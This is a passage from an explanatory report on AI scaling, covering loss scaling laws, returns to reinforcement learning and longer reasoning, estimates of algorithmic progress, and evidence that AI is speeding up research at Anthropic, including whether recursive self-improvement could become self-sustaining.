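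Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion, down from 280 billion) but was trained on more than four times as much text (1.4 trillion tokens, up from 300 billion). It scored 67.5% on the MMLU benchmark, more than seven points above Gopher, and was cheaper to run because it was smaller.

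### What ten times the compute does to the loss

If a developer always chooses the best split, both shortfalls shrink in proportion to C^(−αβ/(α+β)), where C is training compute. The 2022 constants give an exponent of 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible part of the loss, L − E, by 30%, because 10^(−0.154) is about 0.70. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^(1/0.154), or roughly 90, times the compute, and cutting it to a third takes about 1,300 times.

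For a model like Chinchilla, the formula gives a loss of 1.92. Of this, 1.69 is irreducible, 0.09 comes from the model's limited size and 0.14 from its limited training text. Ten times the compute would lower the loss by less than 4%, to about 1.85. The probability the model typically assigns to the right next token (the geometric mean) would rise from 14.7% to 15.7%. Because these small gains multiply, a typical 100-token passage would become about a thousand times as likely under the model.

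Later estimates changed the constants but not the overall picture much. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the formula to 240 of the original data points, recovered from a published chart. It found that the 2022 team's fitting software had stopped too early and that rounding the published exponents had made the fit worse. The new fit has a higher floor (E = 1.82) and steeper exponents (0.348 and 0.366). It also implies about 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used, while the 2022 constants imply about 70.

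*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that general features of today's models fix both exponents at one third. If so, better designs and data would lower A and B, but each halving of the reducible loss would still take the same multiple of compute. This is a hypothesis, though it agrees well with the Chinchilla data.

| Estimate | Loss it applies to | Cut from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
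|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | Whole loss | 11% | 1,000,000-fold |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Reducible part | 30% | 90-fold |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Reducible part | 34% | 49-fold |
| Liu and Gore | Reducible part | 32% | 64-fold |

Extrapolating far beyond the data is much riskier than the narrow range in the last three rows suggests. A scaling law can predict the effect of the next tenfold increase in compute quite well and still predict the one after that poorly. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) fitted the same kind of formula to four published sets of training runs by the standard method, then searched for other constants that matched each set at least as well. At 300 times the largest training compute, the forecasts of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed between these fits by a factor of 14 in one set and 146 in another. Some of that spread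 came from imperfect fitting, but on artificial data even two nearly perfect fits differed 75-fold. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that the fitted constants also nearly always depend on which range of data is included.

### Why a small fall in loss can matter a lot or not at all

The loss averages over every token, but success at a task can depend on very few of them. Suppose a solution to a mathematics problem is 1,000 tokens long and whether it is correct depends on one digit. If better training raises the probability of the right digit from 10% to 90%, the average loss on that solution falls by only 0.002 (ln 9 divided by 1,000), while the success rate rises ninefold. A much larger fall in loss could come from predicting writers' phrasing more accurately, which would not help solve the problem.

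The starting point matters too, since scores barely move while a test is far too hard or far too easy for a model.

One set of forecasts for computer code shows how slowly the percentage of working programs can rise as computing budgets grow. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, raising the budget from $10 million to $100 million lifted that percentage from about 65% to 75%. The same trend implied 80% for a billion dollars and 90% for a trillion. But users had already beaten those numbers by finding cleverer ways to apply existing models, so the trend described the effect of more computing power alone.

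### Ceilings for a given training budget

Buyers and developers care less about the loss than about the scores a finished model can reach. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used six benchmarks and about 7,000 model checkpoints (saved versions of models, many built on the same base) to estimate the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each amount of pre-training compute. This score rises along an S-shaped curve as compute multiplies.

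At 10^24 operations, about three times the compute of GPT-3, the ceiling was 83% on IFEval, which tests following precise instructions; 56% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU; 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a mathematics set; and 42% on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions.

The researchers then checked whether a ceiling fitted to one period's models still held for the next period's. It held on four of the six benchmarks, where the share of newer models scoring below it stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This suggests that on those tests developers needed more pre-training compute to score higher, whatever they did after pre-training. In mathematics, however, newer models kept scoring above the old ceiling.

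The contrast is clearest in small models. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the estimated ceiling for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hard mathematics problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These figures compare models of the same size but not the same training compute, so part of both gains may come from training on more text.

Post-training probably explains much of the difference. Before post-training, models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on mathematics, so post-training had more to add there. The study's measure of compute doesn't include post-training. The evidence comes mainly from models whose weights anyone can download. Zhang and colleagues note that a new kind of training could raise any of the ceilings.

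### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning on checkable problems, a model attempts each problem many times, a program marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The score can't exceed 100%, so researchers describe the gain with an S-curve. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used a formula that can be written as:

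share of the possible gain = 1 / (1 + (M/C)^k)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, M is the amount needed to achieve half of the possible gain, and k sets the steepness of the curve. If k is 1, a tenth of M brings a model 9% of the way to its ceiling, M brings it 50%, ten times M 91%, and a hundred times M 99%. The first two tenfold increases add 41 percentage points each, and the third adds only 8.

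Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single chip) to test this. In their largest experiment, they fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and closely predicted the next 50,000. They also found that the ceiling depends on the method and the model, so a flattening curve shows the limit only for that combination. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61% on their test problems, and a larger model also had a higher ceiling.

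Better pre-training also improves the results of reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) found that models with a lower loss after pre-training consistently scored higher after reinforcement learning.

Gains from reinforcement learning can be narrow. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two open models on mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. In mathematics, training often raised the share of problems solved at the first attempt but lowered the share solved at least once in 1,024 attempts, because it made some successful strategies more common and crowded out others. But on a planning puzzle that the base model rarely solved, one model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% at the first attempt and from 34% to 51%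 over 1,024 attempts.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has written a series of essays on how much computing power these gains require. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) compares two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. On AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, using 100 times the inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times the reinforcement learning compute. A later OpenAI chart fits this estimate, showing a rise from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

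The return is poor partly because reinforcement learning provides little information. In pre-training, the model learns from every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to get a single score. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pre-training. The chips also do less useful work per hour. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* assumes in its cost estimates that reinforcement learning uses 5–20% of a chip's peak capacity, compared with 15–35% for pre-training.

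Developers could nevertheless increase reinforcement learning compute many times over because they started with so little. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, according to Khatri and colleagues. The table shows how total compute changes if reinforcement learning starts at 1% of pre-training compute and then grows tenfold four times.

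| Reinforcement learning compute (pre-training = 1) | Total training compute | Increase in the total from the latest tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09-fold |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8-fold |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5-fold |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2-fold |

On Ord's figures, each of these steps roughly doubles the odds of a right answer on AIME. The first doubling requires 9% more training compute, and the third requires 450% more. While reinforcement learning is a small share of the compute budget, a developer can increase it tenfold within months by shifting chips from other work. Once reinforcement learning takes up half the budget, it can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), another of Ord's essays, cites an estimate that training compute has grown fourfold a year. At that rate, a tenfold step takes about 20 months.

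A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 model already used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. Ord expected other leading developers to reach that point soon, and thought perhaps one more cheap tenfold increase in reinforcement learning remained. He also estimated that matching the improvement from one early GPT generation to the next, which took a hundredfold increase in pre-training, would take a million times as much reinforcement learning.

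Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but disputes Ord's estimate of the slope. Ord had few data points to work from, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis. Methods have also probably improved since o1. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe gained more than twice as much as a common older one from the same multiplication of compute, though these experiments used far less compute than OpenAI did. If the slope were twice as steep, Ord's 10,000-fold increase in compute would become a 100-fold increase.

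The forum post *METR Time Horizons*, written early in 2026, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a sizable part of spending. The ECI had shown no such slowdown by August 2026. This counts against an early slowdown in overall progress, but it doesn't show how well reinforcement learning scales. Developers may have compensated for any poor scaling with larger pre-training runs, better methods or longer reasoning, and they publish too little for outsiders to tell how much each contributed.

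### Longer reasoning

A model can also use more compute after training, by reasoning longer before it answers. On Ord's figures, tripling this inference compute helps about as much as increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold. The two also work together, because reinforcement learning teaches a model to make good use of long reasoning.

The drawback of longer reasoning is that its cost recurs with every use, so 30 times as much reasoning makes each answer about 30 times as expensive. Reasoning also started from a small base. Early chatbots answered almost immediately, so developers could multiply the length of reasoning many times before an answer cost nearly as much as paying a person to do the same work.

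Ord (2025), in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to see how near that point was. He divided the cost of a task by the hours a human expert would need, then compared this hourly rate with METR's $120 for a software engineer. The models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour at the task lengths where their hourly rate was lowest, but far more near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task 2.7 times as long cost about 25 times as much. OpenAI's o3 reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it failed half the time.

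The curves eventually flatten, and extra spending then achieves almost nothing. Ord concluded that record time horizons depend partly on rising spending, and that practical use will lag further and further behind those records. The evidence is moderate at best, because the chart covers only a few models and METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

Epoch AI replies that these costs are temporary. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, but the cost of reaching that score still fell about threefold in eight months. Across such comparisons, the cost of a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. If that continues, an ability that at first requires 100 times the usual spending per task will be available at the usual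 price in two to three years. Costs may fall more slowly for real work than on benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on tests but fail more easily elsewhere.

These positions are compatible, because Ord describes the price of the newest ability when it first appears, and Epoch AI describes how that price changes afterwards. The best model is expensive at first, but a buyer who can wait a year may get the same quality for a fraction of the price.

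### Do diminishing returns rule out several-fold gains?

In *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord points out that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each took about 70 times as much compute as the previous generation. He adds that, under the 2020 scaling law, halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. He argues that in most fields, needing such increases for each visible improvement would be a sign that an approach was failing. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach every level of performance, but the next improvement still takes the same multiple.

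The argument is strongest for the loss itself. If the 2022 constants are right, even unlimited compute could only lower a loss of 1.92 to 1.69 on the same text, a 12% reduction. Percentage scores have a similar limit at 100%.

Each tenfold increase in inference compute adds about 30 percentage points on AIME, which Ord describes as logarithmic returns. Measured as odds of success, the same gains are about fourfold per tenfold increase. Going from 20% to 80%, for example, takes about 100 times the compute and raises the odds 16-fold, from 0.25 to 4, while quadrupling the right answers and cutting errors to a quarter. An S-curve in the logarithm of compute is mathematically the same as a power law in the odds, so a nearly straight line on a chart of accuracy can be several-fold growth on a chart of odds. The odds still grow more slowly than compute.

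Long tasks make the difference larger, because halving the errors per step roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the general formula for a model that completes each step with probability p and fails the whole task after one mistake. The number of steps H that it completes with probability s is:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

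They tested this by having models look up numbers in a supplied list and keep a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. The larger models were nearly perfect on the first step, but without written reasoning even the best of them fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, with no clear sign of diminishing returns over the few sizes tested. Models also made more mistakes when the record contained their earlier ones, though reasoning models largely avoided this. Without written reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100 and GPT-5 over 2,100.

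The formula alone doesn't refute the sceptic, however. If errors per step fell only as fast as the reducible loss, doubling the length of tasks that models can complete would take about 90 times the compute. Ord cites estimates that effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, which would double that length every 22 months. But METR has measured a doubling roughly every four months since 2023. The average loss is evidently a poor guide to reliability on long tasks, and reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are likely reasons.

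Progress can also stay steady despite diminishing returns to compute, as long as compute keeps multiplying. If each tenfold increase in compute quadruples the odds of success, a developer that makes such an increase every two years quadruples those odds every two years. The gains from this source would end if the increases stopped, so they eventually depend on whether developers can keep paying for more compute.

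Ord concedes that financial returns may rise much faster than technical measures of quality. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, a reader similarly argues that OpenAI's costs grow exponentially, but the value it delivers might too. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that this is most plausible when an expensive answer settles an open research problem that a cheaper one can't. For everyday questions, a $100,000 answer is unlikely to be worth a thousand times as much as a $100 one.

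## How much progress comes from better methods, and can AI speed up their discovery?

Each year, better methods have cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of roughly two to three, but much of the benefit has gone to small models that match older, larger ones. Bigger training budgets account for more of the progress in the strongest models. AI now helps find new methods, and at Anthropic it is probably the main reason progress on well-specified tasks has become about twice as fast. Published estimates suggest that this help is still too weak for progress to keep speeding up without more people and chips, but that it is getting stronger.

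### Measuring what compute does not explain

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to reach an old level of performance with new methods and compare the compute. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, did this for image recognition and found that by 2019, matching AlexNet, a model from 2012, took one forty-fourth of the original compute, a gain of 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better methods cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

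Such comparisons only work for performance levels that old models reached. For newer models, researchers usually collect data on many of them, fit a formula that relates performance to compute, and attribute any improvement that compute doesn't explain to better methods. Using this approach, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell about 2.8-fold a year.

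Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, provide a clear example of the calculation. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and corrected them for lucky guesses. They then fitted a formula for the log-odds, which is the natural logarithm of the odds of a right answer:

log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

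C is training compute. The period term is the same for all models released in the same months, so it captures methods that the whole field shares. The developer term captures a company's own techniques, and the remainder is specific to each model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 2.2. At equal compute, models from the last period scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from the first. To gain 0.69 from compute alone, a developer would have needed about 7.5 times as much (10^(0.69/0.79)). That is roughly 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

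This approach counts anything that raises scores without adding to the recorded compute as a better method, even if it isn't one. Newer models also tend to be larger, so it is hard to separate the effects of date and size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument that correcting for this could lower the 22,000-fold estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues by a factor of about ten. The result also depends on which models are included. For the 122 models from major developers, the regression by Mertens and colleagues implies that shared methods added only about 2.2-fold, which is statistically compatible with no gain.

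### What "threefold a year" can mean

A claim that methods become three times as efficient each year could refer to training, inference or small models. For training, it means a developer can produce an equally good model a year later with a third of the compute. For inference, it means the same answers cost a third as much to produce. Epoch AI's very rough estimate that the cost of a fixed capability falls 5- to 10-fold each year refers to inference and includes savings from smaller models.

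Developers often improve small models through distillation, which means training them on a larger model's output. Suppose a developer spends 10^25 operations training a large model, then uses its answers to train a small one with 10^23 operations. If the small model matches an older one that took 10^24 operations, methods seem to have improved tenfold. But this comparison leaves out the large model's compute, without which the small model could not have existed. Distillation also works much better for catching up with the best model than for surpassing it.

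*GATE* (2025), which models the economic effects of AI automation, warns that better methods may reduce the compute needed for existing abilities faster than they create new ones. Effective compute combines both kinds of progress into one number. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) defines it more carefully, as how much extra compute a team would have needed to match the newer model with the older methods, given about three months to adapt them. Nobody runs that experiment for the strongest models, so estimates of their effective compute are always extrapolations.

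| What became cheaper | Period | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training an image model to AlexNet's level | 2012–2019 | 44-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Training a language model to GPT-2's loss | 2019–2026 | 700-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Training a language model to a given performance (statistical estimate) | About ten years to 2023 | 22,000-fold | 2.8-fold |
| Reaching a given MMLU-Pro score, from shared methods only | Early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5-fold | About 3.5-fold |
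| Smallest training budget among major developers that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro | Within 2023 to early 2025 | 50-fold | More than 5-fold |

### Compute at the frontier, methods below it

For the best model of each period, compute mattered far more than shared methods. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the top MMLU-Pro score rose from 30% (Meta's Llama 2 70B) to 85% (GPT-4.5). Training compute grew close to 5,000-fold, while better shared methods had the same effect as a further 7.5-fold increase. In log-odds, the score rose by 2.5, less than the 2.9 expected from the growth in compute alone.

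The 5,000-fold figure is doubtful, however. It depends on an outside estimate that GPT-4.5 took about 4 × 10^27 operations, which is 160 to 200 times the estimate for GPT-4, whereas Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 took only about three times as much compute as GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4.5 also scored much worse than the regression would predict for a model trained with that much compute. If the estimate were about 44 times too high, that would explain the low score, and GPT-4.5 would have used about four times as much compute as GPT-4. Compute at the frontier would then have grown a little over 100-fold and would explain a bit less than two-thirds of the gain.

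Even on those numbers, compute contributed more than shared methods. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates for proprietary models are very uncertain, but compute remained the main driver when they repeated the analysis without the models that depended on that source.

Better methods contributed much more below the frontier. Among major developers, the least training compute used by a model scoring at least 15% on MMLU-Pro fell from about 10^23.1 operations to 10^21.4, the 50-fold gain in the table. Shared methods and companies' own techniques contributed about equally to that gain. Including small developers raises the gain to about 8,000-fold. Within companies, after adjusting for release date, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

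The study probably understates how much better methods have contributed since. It leaves out reasoning models, which need far less pre-training for the same performance, because there was no data on their inference compute. When the ten excluded reasoning models were added to the analysis, frontier progress appeared to depend less on scale.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Bigger budgets may also explain much of the measured progress in methods. A team at MIT looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain and could account for less than a hundredfold in small models, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The team swapped individual components of a small transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, for older versions. Most of the newer components saved less than half the compute. Together, all the changes since the LSTM, an earlier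 network design, made training 7.9 times as efficient, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying their separate gains. Adding published estimates for other improvements, such as better data, brought the total to about 76-fold.

Most of the missing gain appeared when the team compared models of different sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern transformer to reach an easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold efficiency gain from the switch to early transformers. Training on more text relative to model size, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, multiplies that gain by 3.7 at the same scale, and the remaining changes multiply it by 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of it comes from the first two changes, whose benefits grow with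 compute.

This is a long extrapolation, because the largest model in the experiments had only 29 million parameters. Few people have studied how to scale LSTMs well, so better tuning might narrow the gap. But the two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total when the team raised or lowered the measured difference in scaling by 25%.

An example shows why this matters for forecasts. Suppose a new design makes training three times as efficient at a small compute budget, and its advantage triples with every hundredfold increase in compute. If a developer increases its compute 10,000-fold, the advantage grows from 3-fold to 27-fold without any further invention. If compute then stays fixed, the developer keeps the 27-fold advantage, but the measured improvement from this design stops.

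Measured progress can therefore depend entirely on the point of comparison. The MIT team considered a series of ever larger transformers with a mixture-of-experts design, which uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. At small scale, a developer limited to 10^16 operations would have gained about 20-fold from a decade of better methods, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law would give from better hardware.

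New inventions could still help if compute stopped growing, and one as valuable as the transformer would help greatly. But such inventions would be harder to find, because a method that improves only large models can look useless in a small trial, and a developer then has little reason to risk a large training run on it. The MIT study covers inventions up to 2023, so it doesn't show whether newer work on reinforcement learning depends on scale in the same way.

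### How much AI already speeds up research at Anthropic

AI might make up for slower growth in compute by helping researchers find better methods sooner. The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* describes how the company delegates a growing share of development work to its own models. In one internal test, Claude had to choose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

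Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research overall rose quickly during 2026. In August, it said that AI made its research significantly faster but probably not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). It later estimated the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Mowshowitz, and at about 1.7-fold in the documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5.

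On 5 November, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data on training, compute and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

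METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but considered this estimate very uncertain. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its old pace without AI, so AI makes its progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR thought other causes had played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025.

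The measured acceleration could overstate the real one. Anthropic's index consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check, and the company's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Catching up with competitors would also raise the company's pace, even if AI contributed nothing. But an average of past progress could understate the current pace if AI has recently taken over more of the research.

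Outsiders can't check most of this and have to trust METR's judgement, because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's conclusion still carries weight, because its staff saw the evidence and, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected a substantial acceleration. But it describes only one company.

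Anthropic's employees reported much larger gains. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was about double what staff had reported a few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. In a review of an earlier Anthropic report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and noted that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately.

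### The bottleneck formula

Even if every employee really became 12 times as productive, the company would not necessarily make progress 12 times as fast. If AI speeds up only part of the work, the rest takes up more and more of the time. Engineers call this Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster that part becomes. Suppose AI can speed up half of a ten-hour research project. If that half becomes twice as fast, the project takes 7.5 hours, so researchers complete 1.33 times as many projects in the same time. If it becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 5.5 hours, and they complete 1.82 times as many. Even if that half took no time, the other five hours would remain, so researchers could at most double their output.

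| Share of time that AI speeds up | Output if that share is 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.33-fold | 1.82-fold | 2-fold |
| 80% | 1.67-fold | 3.57-fold | 5-fold |
| 90% | 1.82-fold | 5.26-fold | 10-fold |

The formula can reconcile the staff polls with METR's estimate. If staff work takes 55% of the time and waiting for experiments takes the rest, making the staff work 12 times as fast without shortening the waits would double the overall pace of progress. Both the 55% and the 12-fold gain are illustrative assumptions, not established facts.

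The table also shows that as AI gets faster, gains depend increasingly on p, the share of the work it speeds up. When AI speeds up half the work, going from a tenfold speed-up to an infinite one raises output by only 10%. Keeping the speed-up at tenfold but extending it to 90% of the work raises output almost threefold. Progress could therefore seem stuck for a while and then speed up sharply once AI can do the remaining tasks.

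In practice, researchers change their mix of tasks when one of them becomes easier. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding had taken half their time and each result still needed the same amount of code, code output could at most have doubled. So they probably write more code for each result, or code they would not have bothered to write before. That can still help, for instance by replacing an expensive experiment with a cheaper one, but it doesn't mean that research output also grew eightfold.

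### Can AI choose the right experiments?

As AI takes over coding, judgement becomes a more likely bottleneck. Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to choose good problems, design useful experiments and interpret the results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests the part that concerns experiments, using eight AI research tasks in areas such as selecting pre-training data, fine-tuning models and modelling human preferences. The tested model could only describe experiments and read reports. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, did all the programming so that differences in coding ability would not affect the comparison.

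Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. Twenty-four experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, attempted the tasks under the same limits and with the same programming model. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each task as the baseline. If a model needed 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, they counted it as twice as efficient.

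The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert, including salary. The efficiency of the best models had doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months since (interval 1.7 to 5 months).

The quality of the final results improved much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, it doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be real because experiments have diminishing returns. Suppose an expert gains very little during the last 20 of the 40 hours. A slightly better model might reach the expert's final score after 17 hours and count as 2.3 times as efficient, although its final score is barely higher. A laboratory would care about efficiency if it mainly wants the same answers sooner, but more about the final scores if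 it wants better answers than anyone has found.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 solutions that models had submitted as their final answers, and found no structural component that was new to the literature. Most of the more efficient solutions combined known techniques. Among the human solutions, 72% combined known techniques, 20% tuned an existing recipe, 8% modified a component and none invented one. The tasks may therefore reward combining techniques well more than inventing new ones, and we can't tell from them whether people would be better at inventing new methods.

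The tasks were also more clearly defined than much frontier research. When the researchers withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the two models they tested became roughly half as efficient, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Models were worse than the strongest experts at telling a real improvement from chance. Those experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Because every task ran on one chip, TasteVal can't show whether AI would recognise a method whose benefits appear only in much larger models.

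*TasteVal* gives the model a problem to solve, but researchers also have to decide which problems are worth working on. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 research proposals by AI agents with papers that human researchers in the same areas later published in 2026. The agents fell well short of matching the researchers' choices. They were better at finding the directions people pursued than at turning those directions into the specific approaches people used. But the test favours conventional ideas, because a good idea that nobody else pursued would count against the agent. The results are therefore stronger evidence that AI does not yet choose research as people do than that its choices are worse.

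### When would progress feed on itself?

Better AI can find better methods, which produce better AI. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, doesn't necessarily keep progress accelerating, because new ideas usually become harder to find as a field uses up the easy ones. Cunningham and colleagues model these opposing effects. They define an acceleration as self-sustaining if it continues even when the number of human researchers, training compute and other outside inputs stop growing.

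Their condition in the basic model can be written as:

d + r × c > 1

The letters d, c and r are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. A 1% rise in the efficiency of methods directly changes the rate at which researchers make new progress by d%, and changes AI capability by c%. A 1% rise in AI capability changes that rate of progress by r%. The product r × c therefore measures the indirect effect of better methods on research, through better AI.

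The threshold is 1 because growth is measured relative to what already exists. Once methods are twice as efficient, researchers must make twice as much absolute progress each year to keep improving at the same percentage rate. If d is 0.5 and AI gives no help, they make only 1.41 times as much (2^0.5), and the growth rate falls by 29%. If AI contributes another 0.3, they make 1.74 times as much, and the growth rate falls by only 13%. If AI contributes 0.7, they make 2.30 times as much, and the growth rate rises by 15%.

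In fields from agriculture to semiconductors, d has been well below the threshold of 1, and studies of AI software have found that software alone does not reach it either. Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee that progress keeps accelerating, because the AI researchers could also run out of easy ideas. AI can continually make research faster and still have too little effect to sustain an acceleration alone. A doubled pace at Anthropic does not prove that the threshold has been reached, because the company has kept adding outside inputs.

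Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each additional ECI point has raised research productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. They calculate that each point would have to raise productivity by at least 15% for the loop to be self-sustaining, so by this estimate the loop has not reached that level yet. At the index's recent pace of about 14 points a year, 9% a point would raise research productivity 3.3-fold in a year, while 15% would raise it about sevenfold. But the 9% estimate relies on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues say the effect has recently been growing.

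Their calculation also leaves out improvements in research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn found that efficiency on their tasks had recently doubled with every 4.6 ECI points, or about 16% per point. Adding this to the model could make the loop self-sustaining over most of the plausible range, but only if AI directs all experiments, no research money goes to people and the results from small tasks carry over to frontier research. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments account for more than about 30% of spending. The result shows that research taste matters a lot, but it is a weak forecast because none of these conditions clearly holds today.

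### The limit set by experiments

Even if a company could run an unlimited number of excellent automated AI researchers at no cost, they would have to train models to find out which ideas work, and those experiments take chips and time. In the bottleneck formula, the time experiments take to run is part of the share that faster thinking can't shorten. If capability and experimental compute are strong complements, meaning that more of one helps little without more of the other, a laboratory that added many automated researchers but no chips would mostly have a longer queue of experiments. Methods that help only at large scale make this worse, because researchers have to test them in large, expensive runs.

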